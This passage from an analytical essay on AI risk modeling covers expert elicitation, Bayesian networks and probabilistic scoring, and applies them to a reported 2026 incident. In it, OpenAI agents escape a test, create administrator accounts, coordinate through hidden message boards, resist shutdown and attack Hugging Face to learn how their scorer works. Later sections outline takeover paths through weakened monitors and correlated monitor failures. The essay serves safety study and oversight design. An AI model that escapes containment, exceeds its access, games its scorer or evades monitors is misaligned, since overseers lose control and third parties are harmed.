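1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. The categories in the paper allow 560 combinations, so the team keeps a few that are realistic, have been common or seem likely to benefit from AI.
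2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each stage succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who have no useful AI, using crime statistics, case studies and an expert reviewer.
4. Pick a benchmark that bears on each factor, and rank its tasks from easy to hard.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
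6. Combine the answers by simulation.

In the fifth step, an expert might suppose that a particular coding task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. The expert then estimates how likely a criminal gang with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. For each question, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer again.

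For the simulation, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible annual damage. Invented numbers show how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 240 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
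| Probability of success over three stages | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09 | × 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $71 million | × 3.6 |

The expected damage more than triples, although none of the four factors doubles. A capability test gives direct evidence about only one of them, the probability of success.

As in reactor scoring, an analyst changes the risk model to match a finding and recalculates the risk. The method also includes the number of attempts per year, though with AI that number is an expert's guess.

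The team ran one small check on the baseline figures by giving a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist will catch gross errors, at least in cybersecurity.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The stages of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics.

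The researchers used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They compared attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical model that solves every task. The best 2025 scores they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Since GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into the Zero Energy network on every attempt, attackers with the latest models are probably much more capable than those with the best AI of October 2025.

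AI at the 2025 level raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected damage from phishing by amateurs increased most, because models could already research victims and write personal messages to them. A model that solved every task raised the expected damage further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI, and no single factor explained most of the increases across the scenarios.

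Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures are also expected damage per year in each scenario, so anyone who wanted a precursor score would have to convert them. Five thousand attacks that cost $200,000 each add up to $1 billion, but none of them is a catastrophe under SB 53, which counts single incidents. A precursor score would need the probability that a single attack passes the threshold, which depends on the rare, very costly attacks. The method is weakest on those attacks because the experts give ranges for average values, and Murray and colleagues expect this to understate the total wherever a few extreme events cause much of the harm.

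### AI models in place of experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

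Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so their figures can be compared. On probabilities, the AI estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when the simulation multiplies the factors. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI estimate. Close agreement on the separate stages of an attack therefore gives little reassurance about the total.

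The AI estimators also produced an odd result in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where 2025 AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. Part of the explanation is an argument that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled hackers. The rest comes from the shape of the estimates. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

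Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 0 to 140, with a most likely value of 10 and an average of 30. An AI estimator that predicts a small increase might raise the most likely value to 12 but give a much narrower range, from 5 to 25, which lowers the average to 13. Murray and colleagues found that the AI estimators did give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so these two decreases are poor evidence that AI made anyone safer.

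The AI and the human experts both made mistakes. The AI sometimes gave a lower risk for a model that could solve harder tasks, even though it had been told in its instructions that this model could solve all the easier ones too. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

Human experts are at least separate from the systems they assess. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when an AI model estimates the danger of similar models. They would use AI estimates only with human oversight and checks against real data.

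### Networks and bands

Murray and colleagues estimate damage from a benchmark score. A precursor programme would also need to draw conclusions about a model from an incident. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which can do both, and takes phishing as its case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each one to those it influences and a table of conditional probabilities for each. Evidence about one quantity changes the estimates for the others.

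Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts think there is a 50% chance that a new model can tailor messages to each victim. If it can, 10% of recipients will give away a password, and if it can't, 4% will. Before any evidence, the expected share of recipients who give away a password is 7%. If a test shows that the model can tailor messages, the expected share rises to 10%. If there is no test, but analysts learn that one recipient gave away a password in response to a message written with the model, the probability that it can tailor messages rises from 50% to 71%.

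Murray and colleagues draw their models as Bayesian networks too, but they leave out many of the links. Their networks can't show, for example, how success at one stage of an attack changes the probability of success at another. This matters for a contained red-team success, where the tester has got through some barriers and the analyst wants to know how likely the rest are to hold.

More detailed networks need more probabilities. A quantity that depends on three yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of eight combinations, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

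*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, "PRA for AI", that uses broad bands instead of precise probabilities. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect. For each path to harm, they choose one band for likelihood and another for severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. Each band spans about a factor of ten, and Wisakanto and colleagues argue that nobody can justify finer estimates without a history of failures. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

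The NRC's colour ratings are bands of similar width, so the idea has a good precedent. But multiplying several bands produces a much wider one. The framework's basic formula multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. If each is between 1% and 10%, the product is between one in a million and one in 1,000. In the NRC's terms, that range runs from the most minor precursor to a significant one. The true value is unlikely to be at either extreme, but a band this wide would be of little use for ranking findings.

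### A risk estimate that depends on one test result

The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants directly for the probability of a catastrophe, and its study is the clearest case so far of experts revising such an estimate in response to a test result. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments (often called superforecasters). They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, first without conditions and then under 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

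*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the probability at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers.

The rise of 1.2 percentage points closely resembles a ΔCDP, the probability of core damage that a fault adds while it is present. It is 12 times the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor, and the outcome is far worse than core damage. Since that outcome means at least 100,000 deaths, the rise adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

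The two figures also suggest that the experts gave AI at most a 20% chance of passing the test. The unconditional 0.3% already includes the risk if AI passes, and with a chance above 20%, that part alone would exceed 0.2 × 1.5%, or 0.3%. Group medians need not follow this rule exactly, but the experts' other answers fit it, since most did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

It had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey, when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3. On the experts' own figures, the probability should then have moved to about 1.5%. A precursor score would work the same way in practice. Experts would agree beforehand on what a result would mean, and the estimate would change when the result arrived, without a new argument about how worrying it was.

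But the update depends on the assumed link between the test and the epidemic, and later evidence has put that link in doubt. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, held that summer, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it. Forecasters might have given a figure below 1.5% if they had known this, or a higher one if they had known how much models would improve by late 2026. Their answers are now old enough that someone should ask the experts again.

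Another result suggests that the survey could not distinguish finely between scenarios. The median expert put the probability of the epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That is lower than the 1.5% for the virology test, although helping non-experts make a real virus seems a much stronger sign of danger than answering written problems well. The medians are uncertain, so their order may not be meaningful.

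The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards in the 1.25% scenario. They assumed that the most advanced models had to stay proprietary, that developers had protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and that makers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The estimated probability fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the added risk. An analyst could use this as an estimate for several barriers at once, but the measures may never all be in place. Wisakanto and colleagues cite evidence that open models were only slightly behind closed ones. If so, keeping the leading models closed would delay access to dangerous abilities without preventing it.

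*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reaches similar numbers with a different method, a simple model based on past cases and expert judgement. In the model's scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The agreement between the two estimates gives some reassurance about the order of magnitude, but both depend on expert opinion about an event with no modern precedent, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

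### Forecasts of major AI harm

The institute's most recent forecasts cover AI harm of every kind. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert's answers depended heavily on the size of the harm and the speed of AI progress:

| Harm caused by AI | AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
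|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Any | Not given | 62% | Not asked |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters gave the smaller harm a 70% chance of happening by 2050, and the public gave it 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The experts' 62% is about 4% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2050.

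The deaths threshold is close to SB 53's, but the damage threshold is a hundred times higher. Many events cost between $1 billion and $100 billion, so the experts' figure might be even higher under SB 53's definition.

The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and closed a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The institute does not appear to have published a revised forecast since, and it planned to devote its next survey to the benefits of AI. This is a missed opportunity, because the same panel had just given its estimates and repeating the questions in August would have shown how far a serious incident moves expert opinion. Opinion might not have moved much, since forecasters who already gave even odds or better to a disaster by 2050 may have expected something like the July attack along the way.

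### How far experts disagree

In the ransomware study, the experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were confident even though their estimates were far from everyone else's.

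The gaps are wider for more extreme events. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01% and the median biorisk expert at 1%. Using one figure instead of the other in an event tree would change the score by a factor of 100. Averaging them would hide the disagreement.

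### When one skill helps at every stage

Most current risk models treat their factors as independent. Suppose an attack has five stages and attackers succeed at each stage half the time. If the stages are independent, the probability of getting through all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed 80% of the time at every stage, while the others succeed only 20% of the time. The average success rate at each stage is still 50%, but the probability of getting through all five is 16%, over five times higher.

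AI could create this pattern, because a model that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by asking experts to assume that the previous stage succeeded. In the example, an expert would have to raise the estimate from 50% at the first stage to 68% at the second and nearly 80% at the fifth, which few people would do by instinct.

Their method does not allow for links between the other factors. If AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably try it, and defenders who are losing more money may spend more on security. Leaving out the first effect would make the estimate too low, and leaving out the second would make it too high. To add such links, experts would have to estimate how strongly each pair of factors is related, and ten factors form 45 pairs.

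Murray and colleagues note that if testers failed to draw out a model's full ability, the risk estimates based on those tests would be too low in every scenario, and agreement among the estimates would not show that they were accurate.

### What outcomes could check

Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to compare it with, but these models are meant to avoid those outcomes. Ten years without an epidemic that kills over 100,000 would hardly favour either biorisk figure. The chance of such a decade is 86% if the annual probability of an epidemic that severe is 1.5%, and 97% if it is 0.3%.

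Experts have a mixed record of forecasting epidemics. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, experts and laypeople both tended to underpredict its impact in Britain, though the experts were more accurate. It also reports that people predicted COVID-19 cases better than mathematical models did but predicted deaths worse. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* attributes much of the difference between good and bad forecasters to feedback. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, judge their own uncertainty well. People who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe get no such feedback on their main question.

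Experts can find out whether they were right on smaller questions, such as when AI would pass the virology test. Their forecast was wrong by at least five years. That is a reason to distrust their sense of how fast AI is improving, but it does not show that they misjudged how dangerous an AI that passed would be.

Cybercrime offers the best chance to check estimates regularly, because attacks are common. If a model predicts that a certain kind of attack will rise from 1,000 a year to 2,000, random variation of about 60 either way is too small to obscure the difference. Murray and colleagues identify such a prediction in one of their models, which is that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang should carry out many more attacks that both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. Security companies should be able to see the increase. The Forecasting Research Institute's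 panel has also predicted the cybercrime losses that victims will report to the FBI. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

A match would not prove that AI was the cause, because criminals change their methods for their own reasons. The Clop gang, for example, used to both lock and steal files but now often only steals them, so a count of attacks that do both could fall while the danger grew. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and records of software flaws usually omit whether AI helped find them. As attackers adopt AI, a comparison group without it will also become harder to find.

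Murray and colleagues therefore want to publish predictions before uplift trials begin and compare them with the results. A trial with a control group would test one branch of the event tree at a time and separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed that year. Neither trials nor crime figures would test the estimates for attacks much larger than any on record. But if the experts were badly wrong about ordinary ransomware, their estimates for a national blackout would deserve little trust.

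### The case for publishing rough numbers

The modellers accept most of these criticisms but reply that explicit guesses are easier to correct than vague ones. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold is much easier to prove wrong than a developer's claim that a model provides "meaningful uplift". Murray and colleagues also argue that published numbers let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

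Numerical scores can help reviewers find the source of a disagreement. In the dispute over the Browns Ferry reactor fire, reviewers could trace much of the gap between the two scores to one branch of the event tree. They could not have done that with two verbal descriptions of how serious the fire had been.

But reactor analysts could also use thousands of event reports to improve their numbers. So far, people have criticised AI risk models mostly on the basis of their own judgement, which can expose careless assumptions but can't show whether the remaining ones are right. The figures may therefore become more consistent over the years without becoming more accurate.

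Rough numbers can be good enough for ranking safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models could give very different totals for annual damage and still show the same safeguard reducing it most. A company choosing between safeguards could act on that shared result, but a regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release needs the total. Totals based on a handful of scenarios leave out part of the risk, so specialists at the workshop suggested treating them as lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high.

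## Whether precursor scoring can work for open-ended systems

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented AI event for trying the NRC's method. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a security test, and for about two days they had access to another company's systems.

### A trial score for the July attack

The initiating event is the agents' escape to the internet on 8 July. The accident is a catastrophe at SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Because the escape happened, the score is a CCDP, and the analyst does not need to know how often models escape.

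Four barriers still stood between the escape and a catastrophe. The table gives each one an optimistic and a pessimistic probability of failing.

| Barrier | How it fails | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | The agents attack something critical, such as a power grid or a hospital network | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Detection | Nobody notices before they control it | 0.1 | 0.5 |
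| Response | People who find out later do not stop them in time | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Limits on damage | Backups and manual controls do not keep the harm below the threshold | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| All four | Catastrophe | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |

All eight probabilities are invented, so neither product estimates how dangerous the attack was. The two products show how far apart two analysts could end up without either choosing an obviously absurd number. On the NRC's scale, the optimistic score is a tenth of the minimum for a precursor, so the analyst would drop the event. The pessimistic score makes it a significant precursor, a level no American reactor event has reached since 2002. The two scores differ by a factor of 10,000, compared with about 100 for the two rival scores for the Browns Ferry fire.

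Of the four barriers, target choice and damage limits each contribute a factor of 20 to that gap, and detection and response each contribute a factor of 5. Knowing detection and response perfectly would leave a gap of 400, while knowing target choice and damage limits perfectly would reduce it to 25.

Taking the extreme value at every barrier exaggerates the uncertainty, because an analyst who is too optimistic about one barrier may be too pessimistic about another. If each pair of numbers marks a 90% range on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the product runs from about 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of about 120. But the errors are probably not independent, because an analyst who underrates the agents' skill will overestimate the reliability of detection, response and damage limits.

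The analyst also has to decide which barriers had already failed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Under the NRC's failure memory approach, OpenAI's own detection gets a failure probability of 1, so the detection numbers in the table are for detection by the target, Hugging Face. A stricter analyst might decide that Hugging Face also noticed too late and give detection as a whole a 1. The optimistic score would then rise to exactly one in a million, which is enough to count as a precursor.

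The structure of the tree matters just as much. Multiplying all four numbers is correct only if early detection always stops the agents. On 27 June it did not stop them, because staff answered an alert and let the test continue. If stopping the agents requires both detection and a good response, the optimistic probability that nobody stops them is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19, instead of 0.01. The optimistic score becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the pessimistic one 3 × 10⁻³, so the event counts as a precursor with either set of numbers.

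### Data that would narrow the range

Target choice is the easier of the two wide ranges to study. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked, so the choice of victim followed from the task. Researchers could rerun the test in a simulation that included a hospital or a power company. In 300 independent runs, they would expect about three attacks on such targets if the true rate were 0.01 and about 60 if it were 0.2, so they could easily tell the two rates apart. However, the July agents acted as a group. If each run had to launch all 1,200 agents that used the message board, 300 runs would need 360,000 agents. Smaller groups would need less compute but might behave differently.

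These reruns require access that outsiders do not have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, and a way to find out how often similar incidents occurred in training. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum version of METR's report, calls for a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of US transport accident investigators, by law if companies refuse. The reruns are still possible because OpenAI kept the research model in restricted storage.

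Operators of critical systems could measure detection by letting testers attack those systems and recording how often anyone noticed in time. The July record already gives some response times. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down every workload that used the research model's family, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July, nine days after removing the accounts. Regular drills would show whether a delay of that length is typical.

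Damage limits would probably stay uncertain the longest, since nobody can test them by causing a disaster. Engineers can instead study how long a hospital copes without its network and draw on records of past blackouts. Even if the other three probabilities were known exactly, the highest plausible score would be 20 times the lowest.

### Paths that nobody has drawn

The trial tree follows one path, but people who studied the July attack closely worry more about another. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives the personal view of one of METR's investigators. Compared with the cheating that models were known for six months earlier, the attack felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. On this second path, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to find it and draw in newer models. The agents come to control the company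 as it hands over more of its work, and by then governments and armed forces may depend on its systems. In August, Cotra thought models would probably be able to take the first of these steps within six months.

None of this passes through a power grid or a hospital network, so the trial score leaves it out. Cotra's figure cannot make up for the omission because it measures distance, not probability. If agents have completed four of a path's eight steps and each remaining step has a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of reaching the end is one in 10,000.

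Jackson and colleagues consider this the main reason that classical PRA suits AI poorly. Classical PRA works where engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails, which they cannot do for general-purpose models in open-ended settings. Developers could still list some risks, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They also find that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models.

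Analysts can score a narrower outcome than "catastrophe from AI", which has no complete event tree. A tree for "this agent, in this company's network, steals this code" might be usable, though analysts could not present the result as the total risk. An AI programme could measure what its trees miss by publishing them in advance and counting how many later incidents followed a path that was not in them, much as the NRC compared reactor precursors with the plants' own risk studies.

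### Accidents with nothing broken

Some critics reject the idea that accidents are chains of failures. The agents' first message board, in May, illustrates their objection. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for a service that supplied software packages, and OpenAI reports that they used it to leave files for one another without exploiting any flaw. METR understands that the service was never meant to keep its users' activity separate. No part had broken, so a tree of possible part failures would not have included this event.

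System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, whether or not a component has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) argues that older methods work best for systems that do not learn or adapt and that have explicitly programmed goals. A system that includes AI can become dangerous even when every part works as its designers intended.

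System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns the idea into a procedure. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, works through it for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send secret code to outsiders:

1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Mylius focuses on the loss of intellectual property when the agent transmits sensitive data.
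2. Map who controls what. The map includes the agent, the AI models that monitor it, a human auditor and the team that can shut it down.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. Someone might not give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. A shutdown, for instance, could come too late after an attempted theft.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, such as missing feedback or a mistaken belief about what the agent is doing.

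Two of the dangers on Mylius's list resemble events from 2026. The late shutdown resembles the decision of 27 June, and the agent that stores information in local files so that it survives a memory wipe resembles the notes agents left in May. Mylius published the analysis eight months before those notes appeared. It is easy to pick matches from a long list afterwards, but a team that had worked through such a list for OpenAI's test environment would have had a reason to ask what agents could write to the shared service. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Fixing these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

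STPA also has gaps. Barrett and colleagues did not cover systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves, or systems with no single controller. The July attack involved hundreds of cooperating agents. STPA also produces no probabilities, so it cannot replace a precursor score.

An analyst could use STPA to find the branches of an event tree, then estimate probabilities for those with enough data. Event trees can include human decisions and misleading instruments, as long as someone thinks of them. For example, the crew at Three Mile Island cut back the water because it misunderstood the reactor's state, which is a control problem in STPA and an ordinary branch in an event tree. Mylius proposes STPA as a complement to capability thresholds and model evaluations, partly to check what they have missed.

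### Systems that change within months

An AI model may be replaced within months by a successor that behaves differently, whereas a reactor's diesel generators can stay much the same for decades. For example, the branch probability for breaking into the Zero Energy test network went from close to 0 for GPT-5.6 Sol to close to 1 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The obvious remedy is to rescore every release, but testers may not have time to collect enough data. If they try a safeguard 20 times on a new model and it never fails, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Analysts could carry over results from the previous release at a discount. Suppose the old model's safeguard held in 100 tests and they count each one as a fifth of a new test. Together with the 20 new tests, this gives them the equivalent of 40, and the upper bound falls to about 7%. The discount is a judgement, and it would be badly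 wrong if the new model had an ability that its predecessor lacked.

Tools and networks also change. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap, and recommends using AI red teams continuously to check that protections still hold. A precursor programme would therefore have to give each score an expiry date.

### Attackers who choose the weakest path

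An attacker looks for the plant with the worst generators, while a storm hits plants regardless of their generators. Suppose three routes into a network have success rates of 1%, 5% and 30%. If attacks were spread evenly across the routes, like random faults, the average success rate would be 12%. An attacker who can find the best route succeeds 30% of the time. If the defender then reduces that route's success rate to 1%, the average falls to about 2%, but the attacker switches to the second-best route and still succeeds 5% of the time.

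Jackson and colleagues note that existing methods of scoring cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics. In July the attackers were the agents, and they adapted, finding a new way out two days after OpenAI closed the old one.

Analysts can allow for this by specifying an attacker's skill, budget and number of attempts, then using the success rate of the best route that attacker could find. Red teams that are allowed to change their approach during a test provide better data for this than a fixed set of prompts. The result applies only to the specified attacker, and analysts have to revise it when better tools become cheap, but it is much clearer than an average over unspecified attackers.

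### Many copies of one model

The NRC worries about a single maintenance error that disables two diesel generators. Similarly, a weakness in one copy of an AI model is usually a weakness in all of them, because the copies share all of their training. Most of the agents that had spent a long time on the message board joined the July attack, though a few refused.

This affects both sides of an event tree. On the defenders' side, suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of attacks. Both will miss the same attack 1% of the time if they fail independently, but about 5% of the time if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared weakness. OpenAI concluded from the July attack that security controls must be independent of one another, and using copies of one model is a poor way to achieve that.

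If an analyst scored each of the 700 attacking agents separately and added the scores, the pessimistic total would be 0.7 instead of 0.001. Treating the group as one event avoids this, but it is not always clear where one group ends and another begins. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the shared service.

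Shared faults are easier to measure in AI than in reactors. Engineers wait years for enough diesel generator failures to estimate how often two generators fail together. AI testers can send the same 1,000 attacks to two monitors and count how many get past each and how many get past both. The analyst can then use the measured joint rate instead of multiplying the two separate rates. The measurement covers only the attacks in the test set, but it is one of the few inputs a developer could obtain within days.

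### Fixing what was scored

A worrying finding usually leads to repairs, and the score then describes a system that no longer exists. OpenAI rebuilt its test environment after the July attack, so a score for the escape is of little use for judging the rebuilt environment in August.

Reactor analysts handle this by scoring the plant as it was. An AI programme could publish one score for the system as testers found it, to go in the historical record, and another for the system after the repairs, to use in forecasts.

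The second score is doubtful until someone has tested the repair. An analyst who recalculated the risk on 7 July, after OpenAI's first repairs, would have overestimated how well the new controls worked.

Repairs also remove the chance to check whether the original score was right, since nobody will run the faulty system for years to see what happens. Rerunning the old model in a simulation would provide some evidence about the early branches, but not about the size of the damage.

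### Humanoid robots as a more bounded case

Precursor scoring should be easier for a machine with one body and a limited set of tasks. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* identifies 12 ways in which a humanoid robot could injure someone, such as falling onto a worker or dropping a tool. It calculates the probability of an accident from warning signs in the robot's movements:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

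Here m is the number of different warning signs, q is how many signs have occurred in a short period, and a, b and c are constants set to 1.6, 2 and 1.2. In a simulated fall, the robot's foot slips, its torso twists and its weight shifts sideways, all in just over a second. The probability rises from 0.12 to about 0.45 and then to 0.81, and the robot takes emergency action.

The data are not enough to estimate those probabilities. They cover 126 events from 48 research papers, 15 demonstration reports and 63 online videos. Every event belongs to one of the 12 kinds of accident, and a stumble counted as a warning sign only if a hazard followed. There is no record of how many hours the robots ran or how often they slipped and recovered. If a robot slips 1,000 times and falls on someone once, the probability of such a fall after a slip is 0.001, even if every fall in the database began with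 a slip.

The numbers depend on constants that the paper's author chose. The paper reports that changing b by one in either direction leaves the general pattern intact, but the formula's result then ranges from 0.03 to 0.35 after the first sign and from 0.49 to 0.93 after the third. The author presents the fall as a simulation and claims no experimental validation.

*Modeling Dynamic Risk Perception Using Large Language Model (LLM) Agents*, which studies chemical plants, has the same problem. Its 90 cases all come from official accident investigations, so they include no precursors that ended harmlessly. The researchers checked the language model's probabilities against their own estimates for ten other cases and found an average difference of just under 0.08, which is about as much as the model raised its estimate for each new precursor.

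A robot maker could log operating hours, slips and falls until it had enough data to estimate the probabilities from counts. Its list of 12 accidents would not need to change much from month to month. Developers of a general-purpose model could log its runs just as easily, but they would still lack a settled list of accidents.

### Uses that need less than a probability

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose warning levels for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrow intelligence agencies' distinction between indicators (signs that would suggest a threat) and indications (evidence that those signs have appeared). Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, skilled pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour.

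| Level | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several deployments, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4 | Widespread incidents with several indicators, concealment and measurable harm, or systems that act outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
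| 5 | Controls fail fundamentally and harm occurs at scale, or a system pursues its own goals with cascading effects |

Officials can use these levels without estimating a failure probability, and they could agree on one within a day. But the levels are hard to apply when an incident fits more than one. The July attack began in a controlled test, which points to Level 1, but the agents also acted outside their limits and undermined the controls around them, which matches Level 4. Analysts could therefore disagree about the level almost as much as about the score, and they would be less able to trace the disagreement to a particular branch.

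The scale also does not adjust for exposure. Three incidents count the same whether developers ran a thousand agents or a billion, so the level would tend to rise as use grew. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge other limits: future systems may escape control in ways nobody has foreseen, systems at Level 4 may already be in wide use, and events may move too fast for people to respond. They take no position on the current level, but they report that all seven indicators have appeared in deployed systems as well as in research, which seems to meet the definition of at least Level 2.

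The capability thresholds in developers' safety policies require even less. Jackson and colleagues trace part of the idea to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of weighing how likely they are. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the July attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That judgement depends on what the models can do, not on whether they would ever choose to attack a hospital, so it can be made without the two widest ranges in the trial tree.

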